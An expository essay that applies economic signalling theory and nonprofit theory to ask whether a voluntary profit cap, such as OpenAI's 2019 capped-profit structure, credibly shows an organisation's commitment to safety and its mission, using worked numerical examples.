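# Whether a voluntary profit cap is a credible signal of an organisation's commitment to safety and its mission

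## What is a profit cap, and what is it supposed to show?

A profit cap is a limit on the total return that an investor in a company may receive. Anything the investment earns above the limit goes to another party, usually a charity. A company that adopts a cap voluntarily gives up the ability to offer investors unlimited returns, which its competitors keep. Some observers take this sacrifice as evidence that the company's leaders care about their stated mission, because they would not otherwise have made it. The main test of that reasoning is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which announced a "capped-profit" structure on 11 March 2019 and kept it until 2025.

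On the day of the announcement, the technology news site TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment ("100x"), and so can receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would have returned $300 million without the cap, she keeps all of it. If it would have returned $5 billion, she keeps $1 billion and the charity receives the other $4 billion. In general, an investor who puts in *I* under a multiple *k*, and whose stake would have returned *R* without the cap, receives the smaller of *R* and *k* × *I*, and the charity receives the rest.

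In a "capped-profit" company, the cap applies to each investor's return, while the company's profit can grow without limit. The cap restricts investors directly, but it may also make it harder for the organisation to raise money, since investors can usually find another company that offers an unlimited return.

### The structure OpenAI announced in 2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which is a corporation without shareholders. A nonprofit may earn profits but may not pay them to those who control it (the non-distribution constraint), and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general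 intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit added a company named OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In this form of business, a general partner runs the company, while limited partners share in the returns but have little say in management. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner would negotiate a cap on their returns in advance (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, accepted a cap of 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit owned everything above the caps. OpenAI expected this to be by far the larger share, because success would create "orders of magnitude more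 value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including on any decision about payouts. Investors and employees received paperwork that began with a purple warning box, and they signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records that OpenAI also advised investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

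In 2025, OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with shareholders. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The form does not limit what shareholders may earn. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, is also a public benefit corporation. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the attorneys general of Delaware and California conditionally agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI adopt this form and drop the caps.

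### OpenAI's stated reason, and the argument others made

OpenAI presented the cap as a way to raise money for computing power and staff, not as proof of its good intentions. The company expected to need billions of dollars and wanted to "increase our ability to raise capital while still serving our mission", but it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance. Altman, its chief executive, gave the same explanation in 2023, saying that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough as a nonprofit, so it needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". In 2020 he had explained why returns should be limited at all. He argued that a successful AGI developer might capture an almost unimaginable share of future wealth, and that one group of investors should not own it. Both of Altman's remarks appear in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal experts,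 nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's plan to restructure.

Whether OpenAI gave anything up in 2019 depends on what it is compared with. An ordinary start-up's investors keep everything their shares earn, so by that standard OpenAI gave up returns above the cap. But OpenAI had been a nonprofit since 2015, and the change let private investors earn a return for the first time. TechCrunch immediately compared the new structure with the nonprofit, quoting the founders' 2015 statement that their work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

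The clearest statement of the signalling argument concerns a close relative of the profit cap. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a significant part of any enormous profits, well before they have any prospect of earning them. They argued that signing "would send a meaningful signal" of support for broadly beneficial AI. In the full report on the proposal, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim that joining would be a "convincing, costly signal" that a firm meant to develop AI ethically. They were responding to a particular problem, which was that many companies had published ethical principles that critics dismissed as "ethics washing", and a binding promise to give away money would be harder to dismiss.

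A cap measures an investor's return against her investment, while the Windfall Clause measures a firm's yearly profit against the output of the whole world economy. The 2020 report sketched a schedule on which the firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Both take money mainly from gains so large that few companies, if any, have ever produced them, so the argument for one carries over fairly naturally to the other. The argument also circulated close to OpenAI, since the report's lead author gave an OpenAI email address and OpenAI was among its funders, but that is no evidence that OpenAI adopted its own cap to send a signal.

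The argument rests on a distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement someone can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that informs observers because those who lack the trait it is meant to show would have to give up more to take it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies the distinction to AI companies and concludes that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. Observers have to look for conduct that reliably accompanies that intent.

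OpenAI's own later language came closer to this. In written evidence for a Senate hearing in May 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described an "unusual structure that ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission", whose provisions included binding legal commitments capping the profit of investors and employees. Strictly, this is a claim that the structure would restrain OpenAI, keeping it on course whatever its leaders came to want. *Not for Private Gain* uses the same idea when it compares the 2019 design to a sailor who has himself bound to the mast. A senator could accept that claim and still learn nothing about Altman's motives. The senator would be treating the cap as a signal only if they inferred from Altman's willingness to accept restraints that he meant what he said.

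### Who the signal is for

Rosenstock lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as receivers of such signals and notes that the same signal can mean different things to each. Donors belong on the list too, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations.

Recruits who believed the signal might accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere. The nonprofit form seems to have had this effect in OpenAI's early days. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said on *Profit or Purpose?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, that Brockman offered ten AI researchers salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted. Her account is second-hand, and the events predate the cap by several years. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the 2020 report, cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower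 wages than firms with a poor one. If a cap lowered wages by even a fraction of that amount, the savings would offset part of its cost.

A donor decides whether to give and, later, whether to object. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to *Not for Private Gain*. A donor who trusted the cap could regard the new company as a fundraising arm of the same charity, while one who didn't could go to court. Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, did so in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission.

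Customers have less at stake. They might choose a product, or stay with it, because they think well of the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues list this goodwill among the business reasons for signing a Windfall Clause, but add that it depends on the clause being designed robustly enough to convince people that the firm will honour its obligations.

Regulators and legislators could respond to a profit cap by leaving the company alone. The 2020 report acknowledges that a public commitment to share profits could lower the risk of adverse regulation, heavy taxation or even expropriation. Altman described his company's caps in testimony to lawmakers while they were considering rules for its industry. If legislators regulate less strictly because of a false signal, the public has less protection. Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about Musk's lawsuit in 2024, argued for this reason that governments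 should not rely on AI companies to govern themselves.

Rival laboratories have a different use for the information. Askell (2019), who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can weaken each company's incentive to develop AI responsibly, because it rewards speed. She lists high trust between developers as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. A laboratory that believed its rival would put safety before profit could spend longer on its own testing. It might also take seriously the offer in OpenAI's 2019 announcement to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors received reduced or zero payouts. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled such a race mathematically, with firms able to promise to donate extreme profits. In the model,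 firms gained from joining the promise under a wide range of conditions, and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. Bova and colleagues treat credibility as one of the central difficulties, because firms must believe one another's commitments.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose an organisation adopts a profit cap, and an observer wants to know whether it is mission-committed, meaning it would give up profit for its mission, or profit-focused, meaning it would not. The observer can conclude that the organisation is probably mission-committed, and that it will therefore take safety seriously, only if five things are true.

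1. *The cap costs its adopters something real.* A limit that no investor ever expected to reach would take nothing from anyone. The cost depends on how likely the very large returns are as well as on how large they would be. For the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues worked through a case in their 2019 paper: a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 would face an expected cost, in present money, of about $649 million. They called the chance optimistic, and they used the low expected cost to argue that directors could lawfully sign. The same clause thus had to be cheap enough for shareholders and costly enough to convince the public.

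2. *The cap would cost a profit-focused organisation more.* Both types give up the same dollars. But the money above the cap goes to a charity that shares the organisation's mission, and mission-committed founders wanted much of it spent there anyway, so by their own lights they lose less. Founders who care only about profit count the whole sum as a loss.

3. *Outsiders can see the terms.* An observer cannot weigh a sacrifice of unknown size. OpenAI published the 100x figure for its first round, but it negotiated caps partner by partner, and an online post entitled *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* set out to correct readers who had taken 100x for a general rule. Tallarita asks for much more than a headline number. He would have AI laboratories disclose their ownership, charter provisions, major contracts and accounts as public companies do.

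4. *The cap will hold when it starts to bind.* A cap takes no money from investors until their returns reach it, which may be many years after the announcement, if it happens at all. Until then it is a promise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down, so it matters who could make OpenAI pay. In 2019 the company declared itself committed to the mission "legally and personally", and in the same passage reserved the right to update its structure as the world changed. Tallarita's standard is that a commitment should stay enforceable even if the original decision-makers leave or change their minds, and he thinks this requires giving outsiders both the power and the incentive to enforce it.

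5. *What the cap reveals is commitment to safety and the mission, and not some other trait.* An organisation might accept a cap because it wants to share wealth widely, because it needs to recruit idealistic researchers, or because it has a tax exemption to protect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* connects OpenAI's web of entities to the last of these motives. Even a sincere wish to share the gains from AGI is a wish about money, and an organisation could hold it while taking large risks in how it builds the technology.

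## When does giving something up tell an observer anything?

The case for treating a profit cap as evidence depends heavily on the cap being a bigger sacrifice for an organisation focused on profit than for one committed to its mission. This requirement comes from economics, where it was first applied to how employers judge job applicants. Economists also studied what listeners can learn from statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. Political scientists later used the theory of costly signals to explain how governments convince each other that they mean their threats.

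### Statements that cost nothing

An organisation that wants the public's trust could simply describe its motives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such a message. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

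For example, suppose a company's commitment to its mission could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to estimate it accurately, while the company wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because every company would inflate its own, but it can still learn something from a vague report. If companies below 30 report "low" and the rest report "high", the regulator will estimate 15 for the low group and 65 for the high group. A company at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by switching. Companies below 30 prefer "low" and those above 30 prefer "high", so no company has a reason to misreport. With any finer scale, some companies would misreport. If companies wanted an estimate 25 or more points too high, the regulator couldn't rely even on reports of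 "low" or "high".

Crawford and Sobel show that messages carry more information when the two parties want more similar things. When a company seeking trust says it is committed to its mission, the statement carries little information, because a profit-focused company wants the public to believe this about it just as much as a mission-committed company does.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could judge an applicant's productivity, which the employer cannot see when hiring and learns only some time afterwards. He used "indices" for observable attributes outside the applicant's control, such as age. He reserved "signals" for those that applicants can change at some cost, and his main example was education.

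A profit cap is a signal in Spence's sense because an organisation chooses whether to have one. Spence adds that a student need not think of herself as signalling. She studies because the wages on offer make it worthwhile, and employers can still learn something from her choice. Similarly, observers could have learned something from OpenAI's cap even though the company presented it as a way to raise money.

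His numerical example has two groups of workers. Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker who got 1.5 units would keep only 0.5 after the cost of her education, so she does better to skip it and earn 1. A Group II worker would keep 1.25, which is more than the 1 she would earn without education, so she studies. The employer then finds that educated workers are worth 2 and uneducated workers are worth 1, as it had assumed. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units gives the same result.

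Education in this example does not make anyone more productive. The employer can learn from it only because it is a greater burden for less productive workers. Spence called this his critical assumption, and explained that if the burden were the same for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. Economists now usually call it the single-crossing condition, which requires a signal to be relatively less burdensome for the type it is supposed to identify.

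The example also shows that a bigger sacrifice is not always more informative. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a threshold of 1.1, and only demands a bigger sacrifice from Group II workers. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without signalling, because the employer would pay each worker the average of 1.5. Similarly, if a profit cap is already strict enough to deter every profit-focused organisation, making it stricter would not make it a better signal, although the charity might receive more money.

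Spence noted that a difference in cost is necessary for signalling but not sufficient. In his example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units, and neither works as a signal. Three units would cost a Group II worker 1.5 to raise her wage by 1, so she would refuse, and one unit would cost too little to distinguish her from Group I.

Even where a suitable amount exists, the outcome depends on what employers expect. If they assume that anyone without a modest amount of education belongs to Group I, everyone may get that education to avoid the inference. With groups of equal size and a threshold of 0.4, uneducated workers earn 1 and educated workers earn the average of 1.5. After paying for her education, a Group I worker keeps 1.1 and a Group II worker keeps 1.3, so both study and the employer learns nothing about which group a worker belongs to. Spence concluded that a job can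 have a stable entry requirement that "convey[s] no information". A profit cap could become such a requirement if AI companies adopted it mainly because not having one looked bad.

In Spence's job-market model, employers hire repeatedly, see how each group of workers turns out, and correct any mistaken belief about what education indicates about a worker. Observers of AI companies have only a few profit caps to learn from, and each may take many years to affect anyone's returns, so they could hold a mistaken belief about caps for a long time without seeing any evidence against it.

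### A model with two types of organisation

A few invented numbers show how Spence's reasoning applies to a profit cap. Suppose the trust of outside observers is worth *B* = 10 to an organisation, through cheaper recruitment, lighter regulation and similar benefits. Observers trust any organisation that adopts a cap and do not trust any that doesn't. Adopting the cap costs a mission-committed organisation 6 and a profit-focused one 15.

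| Type of organisation | Cost of the cap | Net gain from adopting if *B* = 10 | Net gain from adopting if *B* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-committed | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Profit-focused | 15 | −5 | 5 |

When trust is worth 10, the mission-committed organisation gains a net 4 by adopting the cap, while the profit-focused organisation would lose a net 5 and so declines. The types separate, so observers are right to trust an organisation that adopts the cap. In general, separation requires that the cap cost the mission-committed organisation at most the value of trust, *B*, and the profit-focused organisation at least *B*.

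If the value of outsiders' trust rises to 20, while the organisations' motives and the cost of the cap stay the same, both organisations gain by adopting the cap. They pool, meaning that both adopt it, so an observer learns nothing about an organisation from seeing that it has a cap.

This makes *B* as important as the cost, and *B* depends partly on public demand for ethical conduct. Rosenstock describes calls for transparency and accountability from governments and NGOs as themselves signals that influence how companies behave. As those calls grow, a reputation for good intentions becomes more valuable, and more of the profit-focused companies will find it worthwhile to adopt a cap to gain one. Trust may also be worth more to a profit-focused company, which might make more money out of lenient regulation than a mission-committed one would. If trust were worth 10 to the mission-committed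 organisation but 16 to the profit-focused one, both would adopt the cap, even though it costs one of them much more than the other.

#### Why the same dollars can cost different amounts

Giving up the same sum of money can cost mission-committed founders 6 and profit-focused founders 15, because mission-committed founders value what the charity does with it. Suppose each organisation would give up 15 in expected returns. Profit-focused founders lose the full 15. If mission-committed founders value each dollar the charity spends at 60 cents of their own money, they lose only 6. The cap costs them (1 − *v*) × *D*, where *D* is the sum given up and *v* is the value they place on a dollar in the charity's hands. Spence allowed for such costs by counting "psychic" costs along with financial ones.

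Where the money goes therefore matters for the signal as well as for the charity. If a company had to destroy everything above its cap, mission-committed founders would get nothing they valued in return, and both types would lose 15. With trust worth 10, neither would adopt the cap, and with trust worth 20, both would. Mission-committed founders would sacrifice more than before, but an observer would learn nothing about them, because a sacrifice is informative only when its cost differs between types by enough to make them choose differently.

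The difference can also shrink if the cap costs profit-focused founders less. Those who expect to run the charity might enjoy the influence or prestige that comes with its spending. If they valued a dollar in the charity's hands at 40 cents, the cap would cost them 9 instead of 15, and they would adopt it to gain trust worth 10.

A cap may also make fundraising harder, and a mission-committed founder may need the money as badly as a profit-focused one. If this adds 5 to the cost for both types, the cap costs the mission-committed founder 11 and the profit-focused founder 20. Neither adopts it, because the trust it earns is worth only 10. An observer who took the absence of a cap as a sign of greed would then be wrong about every mission-committed organisation.

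### When the evidence is only partial

The pooling result depends on observers rewarding every cap, whoever adopts it. More sceptical observers would trust caps less once profit-focused organisations began adopting them, which would reduce the reward. Suppose 30 of 100 organisations are mission-committed and the rest are profit-focused, and the reward for a cap is 20 multiplied by the observer's confidence that the adopter is mission-committed. If everyone adopted a cap, confidence would be 30% and the reward only 6, well below the 15 that a cap costs a profit-focused organisation. Most profit-focused organisations would then drop their caps. Adoption stabilises when all 30 mission-committed organisations and 10 of the 70 profit-focused ones have a cap. Confidence is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the reward is exactly 15, so profit-focused organisations gain nothing by adopting or dropping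 a cap.

In this situation, a cap gives observers some information about an organisation's commitment, but not certainty. Real cases are probably closer to this than to full separation or full pooling, because organisations differ in ways the model leaves out. Some mission-committed founders will not find investors who accept a cap, and some profit-focused founders will adopt one anyway, perhaps for tax reasons or because they doubt it will ever apply to them.

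Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a cap should change an observer's confidence. Suppose an observer is at first 30% confident that an organisation is mission-committed, and thinks that 80% of mission-committed organisations would adopt a cap and 20% of the others would. Out of 100 such organisations, she expects 24 mission-committed adopters (80% of 30) and 14 other adopters (20% of 70). When she sees a cap, her confidence should rise to 24 out of 38, or about 63%.

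If she thinks instead that 60% of the uncommitted organisations would adopt a cap, she expects 42 of them to do so, and her confidence rises only to 24 out of 66, or about 36%. The mission-committed organisations behave the same way in both cases and may give up just as much. She learns less only because more of the uncommitted organisations adopt a cap too. If 80% of them did, her confidence would stay at 30%, however expensive the cap was.

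The same arithmetic applies to organisations that decline a cap. If 20% of uncommitted organisations adopt one, 6 mission-committed and 56 uncommitted organisations remain uncapped, so the absence of a cap lowers the observer's confidence that an organisation is mission-committed from 30% to about 10%. If 60% adopt one, her confidence falls to about 18%.

Two observers can also agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the company. Someone who started at 10% and accepted the 80% and 20% figures would move to about 31%, and would still think the organisation probably uncommitted. These rates are invented for illustration. Because there are so few profit caps to count, anyone who applies the method to a real company has to estimate the rates by judgement.

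### Sinking costs and tying hands

In the model so far, the organisation bears the cost of a cap when it adopts one. Political scientists who study threats between states look more closely at when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment credible. She can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or she can tie her hands by making a public commitment, in which case she bears a cost only if she fails to follow through, because voters at home will then punish her.

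Fearon modelled each method as a mathematical game. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning they never incur or create these costs and then give way when a rival challenges them. On average, leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model seems plausible but does not operate in every real case.

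Quek (2020) argued in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that two further kinds of cost had gone unrecognised. The sender bears sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, depending on what it does then. Installment costs are future costs that the sender commits itself to paying whether or not anyone challenges it. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover some of the expense by keeping its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Announcing the base creates no sunk cost, because none of the money has been spent yet.

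CSET's October 2023 policy brief, *Decoding Intentions*, applied the same four categories to AI. Quek had tested how people respond to each kind of cost in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The experiments set the cost attached to the threat at 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

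| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Average credibility at costs of 0, 2 and 10, from Quek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, at once or in stages | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
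| Reducible | Now, with some or all of it recoverable | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more credible than a costless one. The increase for high installment costs was too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that people give less weight to costs the sender has not yet incurred. Low costs did not raise credibility in three of the four experiments. The exception was reducible costs, which raised it at both levels. Quek connects the failure of low costs to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because the sender could have chosen a stronger one.

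These results describe how members of the public judged a threat between two imaginary countries, so they are weak evidence about how an engineer or a regulator would judge a profit cap. They do suggest that people believe threats more readily than the theory predicts. About 54% of participants in the sunk-cost experiment found even the costless threat credible, although a bluffing country could have made it just as easily.

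### Companies as senders

CSET wrote its brief mainly for policymakers who worry that governments will misread one another's intentions about AI. It included companies because they lead much of the innovation in AI and their incentives may differ from those of the states where they are based. One of the brief's three case studies covers how companies develop and release large language models.

CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and from companies in other industries or countries. An observer therefore has to estimate how much the people who adopted a profit cap feel they are giving up. A legislator who would find it hard to give up a billion dollars may overestimate the sacrifice of a founder who is already rich, or who cares more about being first to build the technology. CSET also points out that some signals are unintentional, as they could be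 for Spence's students.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that messages and actions from the public and private sectors can be powerful costly signals when combined. A company's cap would presumably be more convincing if a government had also agreed to enforce it. The summary also mentions tension between transparency, privacy and security. A company that discloses its investment agreements so that outsiders can judge the cap might reveal terms its investors would rather keep private.

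### What kind of signal is a profit cap?

A company gives up a little when it adopts a profit cap. It pays lawyers to design the structure, and it may lose some investors or have to accept worse terms from the others. It cannot recover these losses by abandoning the cap later. But most of the sacrifice comes later, and only if returns reach the limit.

In Quek's terms, those future payments are closest to installment costs. He distinguishes installments the sender cannot escape from those it might never pay in full, and argues that the sender may need to tie its hands to make the avoidable kind credible. The returns forgone under a cap are avoidable if the company can change the cap's terms. A cap is therefore more like a tied-hands promise than a sunk cost, because its credibility depends on what would happen to the company if it broke its word. The resemblance is not exact, because a successful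 company gives up a great deal by keeping its cap, whereas a leader who ties her hands incurs no penalty if she keeps her promise.

The delay weakens the signal even if everyone expects the company to honour the cap. In the earlier example, the organisations face costs of 6 and 15 and receive trust worth 10. If the costs fall due in ten years and the founders discount the future at 5% a year, those costs are equivalent to about 3.7 and 9.2 today. The profit-focused organisation now gains slightly by adopting the cap, so both types adopt it and an observer can't tell them apart.

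Making the payment depend on success creates a different problem, because founders disagree about their chances. Suppose a company would owe the charity 150 if it succeeded, and nothing otherwise. Profit-focused founders who put the chance of success at 10% expect to lose 15 and refuse the cap. Those who put it at 5% expect to lose 7.5 and accept. Mission-committed founders who value the charity's dollars at 60 cents and put the chance at 20% expect to lose 12 and refuse. Adopting a cap under these conditions could be better evidence of pessimism about the company's prospects than of commitment to its mission.

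Finally, an organisation that can get out of a promise will not expect to lose more from the promise than from getting out of it. Getting out might mean legal fees, a settlement with the charity, angry employees or a damaged reputation. When trust is worth 10, a profit-focused organisation will adopt the cap if it expects to lose less than 10 by getting out of it, however much it would owe under the original terms.

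## Does a cap reveal an organisation's motives or change its incentives?

A company with a profit cap might behave better than its competitors for two reasons. Perhaps only people who already care about the mission would accept a cap, in which case the cap reveals what its adopters want. Or perhaps the cap makes profit less rewarding, so that even selfish adopters become more careful. People often treat these as one claim, but either can be true without the other.

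If a legislature made every AI company adopt the same cap, having one would reveal nothing about a company's motives. But investors would still lose any return above the limit, so the cap could change how they behaved. Conversely, founders who would have put safety first anyway might reveal this by adopting a cap, even if it never changed their decisions. If a company later drops its cap, any effect on incentives ends, but the decision to adopt it remains evidence about the people who made it, to be weighed against their decision to drop it.

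### Hansmann's theory of contract failure

Most research on this question concerns nonprofits and the rule against paying out their profits. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the leading theory in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) summarises his theory and then offers an alternative. Hansmann started from the standard view that profit-seeking firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, agree on clear terms and check whether the seller kept to them. He called it "contract failure" when buyers can't do these things.

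Nursing homes are one of Hansmann's main examples. A resident may be too frail to judge the quality of her care or to complain about it, and the insurer that often pays the bill has less at stake. A for-profit owner could therefore spend less on care and keep the difference. A nonprofit makes a legally binding promise to spend all its earnings on its services, and Hansmann regarded this promise as a second, broader contract that protects the resident where the ordinary contract fails. The legal scholar Daniel Shaviro gives the similar case of a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot easily observe what the organisation does there.

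Customers of AI companies are in a partly similar position. They can judge whether a chatbot's answer is useful, but not how carefully the company tested the system before releasing it.

Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might be less efficient without a profit motive, but thought the assurance they give buyers was sometimes worth that loss. He also argued, in Shaviro's account, that the nonprofit form can lead to too little investment in the sectors it suits best. OpenAI said it moved beyond the nonprofit form in 2019 because it was short of capital. On Hansmann's theory, a profit cap is a compromise that gives up some of the nonprofit's assurance to attract investors.

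Several researchers doubt that contract failure explains why nonprofits exist. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argues that the theory fits donors but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. Queinnec, in *Do Not-for-Profit Organizations Meet a Demand for Trust Goods?*, points out that for-profit and nonprofit providers coexist in nursing, medicine and education, which is hard to explain if buyers need the nonprofit's assurance. Hwang and Lund add that nonprofits own successful companies whose products are easy to judge. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and IKEA's profits go to nonprofits. Parents can now consult college rankings, and Hwang and Lund doubt that patients choosing a hospital give much thought to whether it is a nonprofit.

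These objections weaken Hansmann's account of where nonprofits appear. They do not settle the part of his theory that matters for a profit cap, which is whether a limit on payouts makes an organisation behave better when outsiders cannot check its work.

### Why a selfish founder might limit her own profit

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modelled Hansmann's idea mathematically. They showed that a founder with no altruism might choose nonprofit status, because customers will pay more to a seller who has less to gain by cheating them.

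In the model, the founder chooses a legal status and then sells her product at an agreed price. After collecting the money, she can cut costs in ways that lower quality. A school might hire cheaper, less competent teachers, or a nursing home might use sedatives to keep patients quiet. Customers may notice the decline, but they cannot prove it in court. Expecting this, they offer a lower price at the start.

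Cutting costs takes effort. A founder who puts in effort *E*, measured in dollars, saves *K*(*E*), and each further unit of effort saves less than the one before. A for-profit founder keeps every dollar she saves, so she continues until one more dollar's worth of effort would save exactly one dollar, which is where *K*′(*E*) = 1. A nonprofit founder cannot take the savings as cash and can only spend them on perquisites such as better offices, free meals and longer holidays. Each dollar spent this way is worth *d* to her, where *d* is less than 1, so she stops cutting sooner, where *dK*′(*E*) = 1.

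Glaeser and Shleifer state the same conditions in terms of quality, *q*. A for-profit founder chooses *q* so that *c*′(*q*) = *b*, and a nonprofit founder chooses it so that *d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*, where *c*′(*q*) is the money she saves by providing slightly less quality and *b* is her resulting loss in reputation or conscience.

To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose *E* units of cost-cutting effort save 8√*E*, and the founder values a dollar of perquisites at 50 cents. A for-profit founder puts in 16 units of effort and saves 32, while a nonprofit founder puts in 4 units and saves 16. The product costs 40 to make before any savings, and each unit of effort reduces its value to the customer by *m*.

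| Founder's status | Effort spent cutting costs | Founder's payoff if the product is worth 58 and *m* = 1 | Payoff if it is worth 58 and *m* = 2 | Payoff if it is worth 100 and *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 16 | 18 | 2 | 44 |
| Nonprofit | 4 | 11 | 9 | 30 |

A founder who cares only about herself can do better by running a nonprofit. When the product is worth 58 and *m* is 2, customers expect a for-profit founder to reduce its value by 32, so they pay her only 26. She makes it for 8, earns 18, and has 2 left after subtracting her effort. Customers pay a nonprofit founder 50. She makes the product for 24 and spends the remaining 26 on perquisites worth 13 to her, which leaves 9 after subtracting her effort.

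In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, every founder prefers nonprofit status if *m*, which measures how much customers care about quality that courts can't verify, is above a cutoff, and for-profit status if it is below. The cutoff is 1.5 in the example with a product worth 58. Proposition 2 of the article, as printed, reverses the two sides, but the underlying inequality and the authors' commentary both put nonprofits above the cutoff.

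Glaeser and Shleifer also find that nonprofit status becomes less attractive as the business becomes more profitable, as the last column of the table illustrates. If the product is worth 100, the cutoff rises from 1.5 to 3, and a founder facing an *m* of 2 now prefers to be for-profit, because as a nonprofit she would have to turn too much cash into perquisites she doesn't value much. They infer that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit if its founder gains little from extra perquisites.

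OpenAI expected success to create far more value than it would owe its investors. In the model, selfish founders would be least willing to accept a strict profit limit in this kind of business, so accepting one would be better evidence of unselfish motives than it would be in a less lucrative industry. But founders who learned only later how profitable their company could be would have a growing reason to escape the limit. Glaeser and Shleifer say that nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder can't convert to for-profit status and pocket the money.

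The model is also difficult to apply to safety. Its customers pay for assurance because they suffer when quality falls, but many of the people an unsafe AI system might harm are not its customers and cannot reward caution by paying a higher price. A selfish founder would therefore need some other reward for limiting her profits. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that employees and donors may also prefer a nonprofit, so the reward could be cheaper recruitment or larger donations. Without any such reward, she would have no reason to adopt the limit voluntarily, although a legally imposed limit would still weaken her incentive to cut corners.

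### When the choice of status reveals motives

Founders may also care about quality for its own sake. If a founder values each dollar of quality her customers receive at *a*, she also loses something when cost-cutting lowers that quality. She sets *K*′(*E*) = 1 + *am* if her firm is a for-profit and *dK*′(*E*) = 1 + *am* if it is a nonprofit.

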